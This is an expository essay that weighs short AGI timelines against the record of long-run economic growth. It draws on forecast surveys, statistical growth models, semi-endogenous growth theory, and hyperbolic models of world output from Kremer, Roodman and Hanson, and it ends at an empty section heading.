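# Short AGI Timelines and Long-Run Growth Trends

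## The conflict between short AGI timelines and ordinary growth forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the work humans can do. Many people at AI companies expect to build it within a few years. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist, and the most useful ones assign probabilities to many dates instead of naming one. For the same years, economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the same total for the whole world.

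Some AI researchers and executives expect much faster growth over the next decade than official forecasters do. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of the fast forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says AI could raise growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read that as growth of 100% a year, though two doublings over a decade would require only about 15% a year. Official forecasters expect growth to stay close to its recent pace. *AI's phony war?*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project US growth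 of under 2% a year for the next decade, while Goldman Sachs, among the most bullish of the big banks, projects just over 2%.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, collects forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth for roughly 2025 to 2035. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes his chart, which groups them into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Almost all the economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, while the insiders expect much more, up to about 30. The written version, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), covers fourteen published estimates, twelve of them below 3 points. The table gives eight, from universities, a bank, the OECD (an economic organisation of mostly rich countries) and the research group Epoch AI.

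| Forecast | Date | Annual growth | Quantity that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | +0.07 points | US total factor productivity |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton Budget Model) | September 2025 | +0.15 points | US productivity and GDP |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief (OECD) | December 2024 | +0.25 to 0.6 points | US total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | +0.68 to 1.3 points | Productivity |
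| Briggs and Kodnani (Goldman Sachs) | March 2023 | +1.5 points | US labour productivity |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | +2.8 points | Productivity and output |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | 18% | Output, if machines take over all work within 20 years |
| Erdil and colleagues (Epoch AI) | March 2025 | 30% | Gross world product by 2035, on a model's default settings |

These figures are not directly comparable. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for, so a point of TFP growth is not quite a point of GDP growth. Cunningham's column shows growth above a baseline, while the 18% and the 30% are total growth rates. Those two rates are also closer to scenarios than to predictions. Ege Erdil, lead author of the Epoch model, has said he does not personally predict 30% average growth in the US over the next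 ten years.

Much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will do. Acemoglu assumes that 20% of US tasks are exposed to AI and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Korinek and Suh assume 100%. Smaller differences in the inputs also matter. Acemoglu uses the same formula as Aghion and Bunel, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out, but their estimates differ about tenfold.

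### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. People judge such percentages badly, and the doubling time, the number of years output takes to double, is easier to picture. It is approximately 70 divided by the percentage rate, which gives 35 years at 2% growth and 7 years at 10%. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), with g as a decimal. The approximation is too low at high growth rates, giving 2.3 years at 30% when the exact figure is 2.6.

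Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defines explosive growth as 30% a year, ten times the rate of about 3% at which the world economy has grown since 1900. At 30%, the economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Other writers use a threshold of 15% or refer loosely to "double digits", so a probability of "explosive growth" is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

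Moll and Imas suggest first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the annual growth rate that requires. Becoming twice as rich requires 4.7% a year, more than double today's US rate. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its present size. Moll and Imas expect most people who use this method to arrive at lower growth rates than people who start from percentages.

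Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant (dY/dt = gY), so every doubling takes the same time. It is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises with the size of the economy (dY/dt = aY^(1+b), with b above zero). If b = 1 and the first doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5, and the curve reaches infinity after 80 years. No economy can do that, so a hyperbolic curve must stop describing the world before then, though it can still fit the past. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observes that GDP per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth of gross world product has accelerated a great deal over the last 10,000 years.

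Measured GDP, which the forecasts here predict, is also an imperfect measure of prosperity. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP tracks prosperity well between countries and within one country over time, but only weakly between different possible technological futures. AI could therefore change life a great deal without a matching jump in measured GDP.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

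Forecasters who give dates for AGI define it quite differently. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, requires that it do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, require most economically valuable work at or above human level. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, require almost any intellectual task, which leaves out plumbing and nursing. A system could meet the intellectual definition years before robots are good enough to meet Cunningham's.

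Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The median date for the "full automation of labour" was 2116, 69 years later. The two dates should be close together, because a job is a bundle of tasks and a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Some of the gap must come from the wording of the questions, which is a reason to distrust the precision of either date.

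In early 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, put AGI at about 2033, 14 years before the survey's 2047. The gap mixes disagreement about AI with disagreement about what counts as AGI, so it doesn't measure how much more optimistic the crowd is than the researchers. Sarma and colleagues warn that the Metaculus question sets a lower bar than many common definitions, since the platform needs criteria that someone can check. A person who expects AGI by an easier definition in 2033 should expect it by a harder one no earlier, but this ordering need not hold between different people's forecasts.

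Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between the year a capability first exists, probably inside one company, the year it is widely used, and the year it shows up in productivity or employment. AI researchers mostly forecast the first, and economists mostly forecast the last. An AI researcher who expects a capability to exist by 2030 and an economist who expects it to have no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

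### Base rates and the choice of comparison

We can judge a forecast of fast growth in two broad ways. We can take the inside view and reason from the causes at work in the case, such as what AI systems can do, how fast they improve, and what happens to output when labour becomes cheap. Or we can take the outside view, which means setting those details aside and looking at how similar cases turned out.

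Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, gives a good example of why people trust the outside view. At the end of the 1960s, an economist could have argued without sounding absurd that growth in the leading economies was about to double, because of the coming internet, faster and cheaper travel, and more sophisticated finance. Instead, US growth slumped after 1970 and has disappointed ever since.

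The outside view needs a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar, and a base rate, the frequency of the event within that set. Here the answer depends mostly on which class is chosen. In the leading economies over the last 150 years, no decade out of fifteen brought anything like a tenfold rise in the growth rate. In Asterisk's 2023 debate *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu looked further back and argued that acceleration on this scale is "something of a historical norm", because farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers and industrial societies faster again. He added that countries catching up with richer ones have often had double-digit growth. Catch-up growth is a weak guide to the US, though, because it has no richer economy to copy from.

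### Three claims that cannot all hold

With definitions and dates fixed, the puzzle comes down to three statements:

- AGI arrives by 2035.
- Within five years of arriving, AGI raises growth to 10% a year or more.
- Growth stays near 2% a year through 2040.

Any two of the three claims can be true together, but then the third is false. The conflict also depends on the dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and the acceleration in 2038 can accept an official ten-year projection in full, because it ends before the acceleration starts.

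Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Douglas reject the forecast that growth will stay near 2%. The economists at the low end of Cunningham's table instead reject AGI by 2035, usually without giving an argument. Their models include little beyond the tasks that recent AI systems can handle. O'Neill and colleagues think most of the disagreement arises because AI researchers expect AGI and economists, with a few notable exceptions, do not.

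That explains the published models better than it explains economists' opinions. Cunningham points to a 2026 survey in which experts expected "rapid" AI progress by 2030 to add only about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The survey's "rapid" scenario is close to his definition of AGI, so these respondents accept AGI for the sake of argument but don't expect growth to accelerate sharply.

Some economists who are impressed by AI also doubt that it will soon cause explosive growth. Conversable Economist (2026) summarises an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19% in total. Spread over a few decades, that gain would hardly show in the annual figures. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next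 10 to 15 years because AI will affect GDP with long and variable lags. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which is above the ordinary 2% forecast but much closer to it than the insiders' forecasts are. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* notes that Anthropic's own scenario model reaches 15% only in its extreme case, which is not a prediction.

Cunningham's objection to this position depends on how AGI is defined. Jones expects modest growth because some tasks stay slow or scarce and hold back the rest. If people can do those tasks and machines cannot, then by the every-task definition AGI has not arrived, and Jones has given up the early date. The objection is weaker against limits that would remain even with AGI, such as land, energy, regulation or customers who want to deal with a human. Cunningham doubts that these could hold growth near its present rate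 for long, but he grants that his kind of AGI may be centuries away.

### The consistency rule

Few people hold any of the three statements with certainty, so the useful test is one for probabilities. Let A be the arrival of AGI by some date and F be fast growth by some date. Then

P(F) = P(A) × P(F given A) + P(not A) × P(F given not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so the probability of fast growth is at least the probability of AGI times the probability of fast growth given AGI.

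Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to AGI by 2035 and a 50% chance to fast growth by 2040 if that happens. They must then give fast growth by 2040 at least a 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% chance. If they also say that its chance is 2%, one of their three numbers has to change, though the arithmetic doesn't determine which. The calculation works only if the definition of AGI and the deadline for fast growth stay the same throughout, and casual forecasts often vary both.

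A 15% chance of fast growth is consistent with a central forecast of 2%. If fast growth means 30% a year and growth is otherwise 2%, the median outcome is still 2%, because the slow case has an 85% chance. The mean is 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 2% = 6.2%. So a person can agree with the official forecasters about the most likely future and still expect, on average, about three times their growth rate. The median changes only when the chance of fast growth exceeds one half.

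The rule also lets us turn a stated chance of fast growth into a ceiling on the other numbers. In August 2026 a group that included Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed a bet on whether US GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the stakes as $60,000 on fast growth and $240,000 against it, which makes the break-even probability 60 / 300, or 20%. A sceptic who gives fast growth at most a 20% chance, and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in time to matter, can give fast growth at most a one-in-three chance if AGI does arrive in time. Money is worth less to people after a boom, so the odds are only a rough guide to what each side believes.

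The same division applies to an older set of forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts) for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. After long debate, the median was 2.5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts, Asterisk reports. If a forecaster puts the chance of such growth at 2.5% and the chance of AGI arriving early enough to affect growth before 2100 at 50%, then the chance they give to such growth if AGI arrives can be at most 5%. For a forecaster who starts from 25%, with the same odds on AGI, the limit is 50%.

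## What two centuries of steady growth support

Forecasts of ordinary growth start from the steady record of the United States, where GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Davidson counts the Great Depression as the only real exception. Economists usually take the US to represent the frontier, meaning the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. The trend is less regular in England and Western Europe. Growth was also slower before 1870, so the steady period covers about 150 years of the last two centuries.

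Electrification, cars, computers and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, and none of them permanently raised the growth rate. But without them, growth would probably have faded as the gains from steam and railways ran out. New technologies of this size may be what keeps growth at 2%, so a forecaster who adds AI's expected contribution to a 2% baseline could be counting the same growth twice.

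### The size of the deviations

*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) reports average growth in GDP per person over four long periods.

| Period | United States | OECD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1930 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1931–1960 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 1961–1990 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 1991–2017 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 3.0% |

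Income per person in the OECD countries rose ninefold between 1900 and 2017, or 1.9% a year. Their best period, which includes the later part of the post-war boom, was only about 1 percentage point above that average. One decade of 10% growth and two of 2% growth would have produced a 30-year average of about 4.6%.

Growth varies more over shorter periods. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, about half as fast over the next two decades, and close to 3% again from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. US GDP grew by more than 10% in several years of the 1930s and early 1940s, but the country was then recovering from the Depression and mobilising for war, and output fell after 1945.

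US labour productivity growth has risen again, from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) summarises an analysis by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who doubts that AI is the cause. He thinks firms kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and have since let them go. This labour hoarding helps explain which industries became more productive, while six measures of AI use do not. TFP, corrected for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. One year of TFP data is noisy, so Luck's explanation could be wrong. Even then, an extra percentage point of productivity growth would be within the normal variation of the last century.

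### Statistical forecasts over 50 and 100 years

Müller and colleagues built their model to forecast growth over 50 and 100 years, mainly for climate change research. They use GDP per person in 113 countries that produce 96% of world output, going back to 1900 where records allow. They fit a straight line and a set of slow waves to each country's series, keeping only movements that take longer than about 14 years. This removes recessions and other short swings, and reduces 118 annual figures to 17 numbers. A century of data gives about as much information about the long-run growth rate as 16 independent observations would.

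The model then splits the logarithm of each country's income into two parts, y = f + c. The common part, f, follows average income in the rich countries. The other part, c, is the country's own distance from f, and it typically takes centuries to shrink. Growth in f consists of a slowly drifting average plus shorter-lived shocks. Estimates of how much each component has moved in the past yield a probability distribution for future growth.

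The resulting ranges are wide. The 67% interval for average US growth over the next 50 years runs from 0.6% to 2.7% a year. Income per person would rise by about a third at the bottom of that range and nearly quadruple at the top. The 90% intervals for individual countries are typically 5 percentage points wide. The common part has a median growth rate of 1.9% a year over 100 years, with a 67% interval of 0.9% to 2.7%.

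The width of the ranges depends partly on judgement. The data provide very little information about how far the average growth rate can drift, and the authors' final estimate of this hardly differs from their initial assumption. They accept that other people might start with a different assumption. Assuming more drift widens the range and lowers the median, because the model then gives more weight to the recent slowdown.

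No reasonable choice brings 10% growth into view, as a rough calculation from the model's estimates shows. The shorter-lived shocks have a standard deviation of 3.3 points a year, or about 1.05 points when averaged over a decade. Drift adds about 1.1 points, and uncertainty about the long-run average adds about 1. Together they give

√(1.05² + 1.1² + 1²) ≈ 1.8 points.

A decade at 10% would be 8.1 percentage points above the median of 1.9%, or about 4.4 standard deviations. The probability of that under a normal distribution is about 1 in 200,000. If we put both the shocks and the drift at the top of their 90% ranges, the probability is still below 1 in 1,000.

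Those odds assume that growth keeps coming from the process that produced it between 1900 and 2017, and they leave out the chance that this process changes. By the consistency rule, a 10% chance of a technology that changes it, and a 20% chance of 10% growth if that happens, imply at least a 2% chance of 10% growth, far more than the model's 1 in 200,000. Some users of the model also remove its most extreme results. *The Social Cost of Carbon*, which needed projections up to 300 years ahead, censored incomes in the far tails as implausible.

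Economists give similar answers when asked directly. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, surveyed experts on growth through 2100 and compared their answers with a statistical forecast. Both methods showed more uncertainty than climate studies usually assume. The paper puts median growth in world GDP per person at 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Growth one standard deviation below the median would make people about 2.4 times as rich in 2100 as in 2010, while growth one standard deviation above it would make them 17 times as rich.

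Every expert in the survey was at least 90% sure that growth would average less than 5%. Davidson gives several reasons not to put too much weight on this. The organisers supplied growth data for 1900–2000 but nothing about earlier accelerations or about AI. They also did not ask about outcomes that the experts considered less than 10% likely. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Since they saw much the same century of data as the statistical models, their agreement with those models adds little evidence.

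### Official baselines and their treatment of AI

Official forecasters usually forecast total GDP about ten years ahead, and total GDP also grows when the population does. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), projects US GDP growth of 2.2% in 2026 and an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Growth per person is lower still, so the CBO expects it to fall short of the historical 2% over the next decade.

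In its forecast, the CBO expects investment in AI and its wider use to raise TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. That would make the economy about 1% larger by 2036. CBO (2026) also expects the labour supply to grow slowly as the population ages, which offsets some of the gain.

Other baselines are a little higher. American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* notes that the Federal Reserve was more optimistic than CBO about 2026 to 2028. The administration expects 3.0% a year, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical forecast from government agencies and private firms at 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

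OECD economists expect much more from AI than the CBO does. They estimate, in work cited by Karger and colleagues, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth over ten years in countries where it can affect a large share of work. If we replace the CBO's 0.1 points with the top of that range, US growth comes to about 3%.

These numbers are weaker evidence for steady growth than their agreement suggests, because they mostly extrapolate from the same past growth. Davidson reviewed studies that project world output to 2100 and found that most project steady growth because they assume technology will improve at a constant percentage rate. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed gave reasons for staying close to the trend, including past growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population and the way earlier technologies affected the economy. Slow adoption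 and ageing are separate arguments about causes, but the other two restate the historical record.

### How accurate long-run forecasts have been

Few people have checked long-run growth forecasts against the outcome, partly because doing so takes a decade or more. Morikawa (2020), in *Most Long-Term Growth Forecasts by Economics Researchers Biased Upwards*, checked ten-year forecasts that economists made for Japan in 2006 and 2007 and found that most were too high. The global financial crisis began soon afterwards, so some of the error may have been bad luck. But forecasters elsewhere were also too optimistic before the crisis. Consensus Economics' *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* describes how long-term forecasts fell after 2009 and attributes part of the change to problems with demography, investment and productivity that predated the crisis.

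Müller and colleagues tested their model by fitting it to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and forecasting the next 20 to 40 years. The forecasts for the component common to all countries held up, though there were only six and they overlapped. The 1977 forecasts for how each country would do relative to that component were too optimistic. About half the countries finished in the lowest quarter of their predicted range, when only a quarter should have. The country forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well.

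Both the survey and the model overestimated growth, which is a reason to distrust optimistic forecasts for an ordinary decade. It is a poor reason to dismiss a forecast of AI-driven growth, though, because these tests cover no period in which frontier growth accelerated sharply.

### Why growth could slow down

Davidson points out that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, while GDP per person has grown at a constant rate. This is puzzling because growth should have sped up if each researcher always added the same percentage to technology.

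Semi-endogenous growth theory explains this by assuming that ideas get harder to find, so each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last. The best-known evidence is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which compares the growth an industry achieves with the number of researchers it employs. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

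The theory fits in one equation. Let A be the level of technology and S the number of researchers. Then

growth of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β).

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Now let the number of researchers grow at a constant rate n. For growth of A to stay constant, the right-hand side must stay constant too. S^λ grows at the rate λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. They cancel when the two rates are equal, so

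growth of A = λn / β.

Technology growth tends to return to this rate. If technology grows faster, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty, and growth speeds up. In standard growth models, GDP per person grows at the same rate as technology in the long run.

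If λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, 4% annual growth in the number of researchers produces 2% annual growth in technology. If the number of researchers then grows at only 2% a year, technology growth slowly falls towards 1%, and is still about 1.3% after 35 years. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology growth falls towards zero, taking 25 years to drop from 2% to 1% and another 50 to reach 0.5%.

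For a while, the number of researchers can grow faster than the population, as a larger share of people go into research and countries such as China and India train more scientists. But that share cannot rise forever, so eventually the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population. Population growth is likely to slow this century, and Davidson concludes that stagnation is highly plausible.

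A cautious forecaster therefore has good reason to expect growth below 2%. Growth would stay at 2% only if something made up for the missing researchers. AI could do that without raising growth above 2%, so a forecast of steady growth may already assume a lot of help from AI.

### A record without general automation

None of the technologies in this record replaced human labour in general. Tractors, assembly lines and computers took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Workers stayed scarce, which limited what more machines could achieve. As Davidson explains, once every worker in a factory is busy running machines, another machine adds very little. AGI that could do every task, including physical work, would run the machines itself.

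Several important technologies have arrived since 1870, but we have never seen what happens to growth when human labour stops being scarce. The growth record is therefore good evidence that fast growth is unlikely without AGI, but very little evidence about how likely it is if AGI arrives.

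## What ten thousand years of growth support

Over the last ten thousand years, the world economy's growth rate has risen about a hundredfold. In the estimates Davidson uses, gross world product first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400, and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades.

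These are growth rates of total output, while the steady 2% in the American record is growth per person. For most of history, total output rose mainly because the population grew.

### The mathematics of hyperbolic growth

Hyperbolic growth follows the equation

dY/dt = sY^(1+B),

where Y is output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, sY^B. Each doubling of output therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, which is 1.41 when B = 0.5.

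To find out when the curve reaches infinity, it helps to follow Y^(−B), which shrinks as Y grows. Its rate of change is −B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt. Substituting the equation for dY/dt leaves −sB, which is a constant, so Y^(−B) falls in a straight line:

Y(t)^(−B) = Y(0)^(−B) − sBt.

Output is infinite when the left side reaches zero, at t = Y(0)^(−B) / (sB). Today's growth rate is g = sY(0)^B, so the waiting time is simply

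T = 1 / (B × g).

With B = 0.5 and growth of 3%, T is 1 / (0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Growth would pass 30% about seven years before the end of that period, when the economy was 100 times its present size. So a forecaster who trusted this curve and started from today's growth rate would expect explosive growth in about 2086, long after most of the dates AI researchers give for AGI.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates that B lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The projected date of divergence depends on which years are extrapolated. Extrapolating from the years 0 to 500 puts it between 1700 and 2000, from 500 to 1000 around 2100, and from 1300 to 1950 in the later 20th century, so most of the projected dates have passed.

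### The forecast of infinite population in November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted this equation to world population in 1960. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes their data as 24 estimates running from the year 0 to 1958. Their formula was

population = 179 billion / (years remaining until late 2026)^0.99,

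which corresponds to B of about 1. It stayed within about 7% of the historical estimates on average, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster did not believe that this would happen. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, he used the equation to draw attention to population growth.

The forecast did well for more than thirty years. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was slightly above the formula's figure. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000, when the formula gives 6.9 billion people and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. For early October 2026, weeks before the date, the formula gives more than a trillion people, while the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

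Population growth fell below the rate the curve required long before the total fell below the curve. The formula requires annual growth of roughly 1 divided by the number of years remaining, which is 1.7% in 1968 and 2.1% in 1980. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By 1980 it was below the required rate, but faster growth in earlier years had put the total above the curve. The total stayed on or above it until the 1990s, so anyone checking only the total would have noticed the slowdown well over a decade late.

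The slowdown happened because people had fewer children as they became richer, not because of famine or overcrowding. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) gives the world average as 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–2020.

### More people, more ideas, more people

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) offered an economic explanation for the curve. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves technology faster for everyone. Kremer also assumed that before modern times, better technology led to larger populations rather than lasting gains in income, because families grew until income per person was back near subsistence. This second assumption, which economists call Malthusian, has some direct support from Ashraf and Galor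 (2011), who found that in the centuries up to 1500, better technology had no statistically detectable effect on income per person.

Put together, the two assumptions produce hyperbolic growth. Let output be A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is below 1 because land is fixed. Output per person is then A × P^(α−1). For this to stay at subsistence, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If technology grows at the rate cP, because each person has some chance of a useful idea, then

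growth of P = cP / (1−α).

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so B = 1. If ideas get harder to find, B falls, but not necessarily to zero. Combining the semi-endogenous equation with this model gives B = λ − β(1−α), which is 0.4 if λ = 1, β = 2 and α = 0.7.

Kremer tested the theory on societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with larger populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on a single data series for the whole world. But few such societies have existed, and the ones with more people generally also had more land and more species to domesticate, which could have produced the same result.

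The loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, and in the richest countries this stopped happening in the late 19th century. Davidson dates the change to about 1880. Roodman describes a leading explanation from the economist Oded Galor, which is that advancing technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Without the link from output to people, the theory predicts that growth should soon stop accelerating, as it did in the leading economies.

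Roodman is less sure that this is settled. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but growth in income per person did not fall with it. If population growth were the source of steady income growth, he would expect at least some slowdown. A rising share of people working in research could have made up the difference, but then the steady 2% growth depends on two trends happening to offset each other. Roodman therefore thinks the steady period could be a temporary departure, about a century long, from an accelerating trend.

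### Roodman's stochastic model

Earlier researchers mostly drew a smooth curve through the data and treated deviations from it as measurement noise. Roodman builds chance into growth itself. At every moment in his model, output grows by the hyperbolic term, gains or loses a little at a constant rate, and receives a random shock that affects all later growth. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. In this model, actual history is one of many that could have happened, and Roodman fits the model by finding the values of s, B and the other parameters that make that history most probable.

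Roodman's preferred version uses gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, though he also tried other data. The preferred version gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 1 million BCE to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
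| From 1 million BCE to 2019, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

One comparison in the table casts some doubt on the model. Fitted to data up to 2000, the model gives a median of 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data delays the median by sixteen years, to 2047.

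The waiting-time formula shows why. If B is 0.55 and infinity was 28 years away in 2019, growth that year should have been about 1 / (0.55 × 28), or 6.5%. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing only about 3.7% a year. Using that actual rate in the formula moves the date of infinity to about 2069. This rough calculation ignores the random shocks, but Roodman's own checks agree with it. Growth was faster than the model predicted in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below the predictions. Independent random shocks should not produce long runs of errors in the same direction.

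The model also fails on income per person. When Roodman fits it to incomes in France, which he uses to represent the technological frontier, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. The case for a hyperbolic curve therefore depends on total output, which reflects population for most of the record.

If the model is right, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, but the chance that the model is wrong is clearly much larger. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and he considers collapse possible. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy accelerates as before, then exhausts the resources and falls to zero. On this reading, the long record supports a wider range of possible futures,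 both better and worse, which is a weaker claim than that a boom is approaching.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The same history can look like a few long periods of constant growth with jumps between them. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits three such periods to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it becomes the largest part of the economy |
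|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each new growth mode starts small inside the old economy and grows at its own constant rate until it dominates. Hanson's model allows transitions to be sharp or gradual. When fitted to the data, it gives a sharp transition to farming, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, and a gradual one to industry, since machines helped farmers and better farming freed workers for factories. The model misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson's model fits better partly because it has more adjustable parameters.

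Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a further mode brought a similar jump, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. In the abstract of his later version, Hanson describes the doubling time as "days, not years". His estimates of when this might happen range from 1976 to 2120, depending on which past mode the current one resembles and on how he measures a mode's length. To get a third comparison, he must count the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode. With so few cases, the calculation shows how large past jumps were but can hardly predict when the next one will come.

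Hanson also checked how his approach would have done in 1900. A simpler version, which adds four exponentials, would have predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, very close to the actual 37-fold. The version in the table, which he prefers, would have predicted 22-fold. That version also implies that industrial growth will rise much further, towards about 12% a year, but there has been no sign of this since he wrote.

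More recent work on productivity also finds jumps, though much smaller ones. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and that this amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between the steps, percentage growth slowly declines. The dates don't match Hanson's, but the pattern of long stable periods and rare changes is similar.

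### The quality of the ancient data

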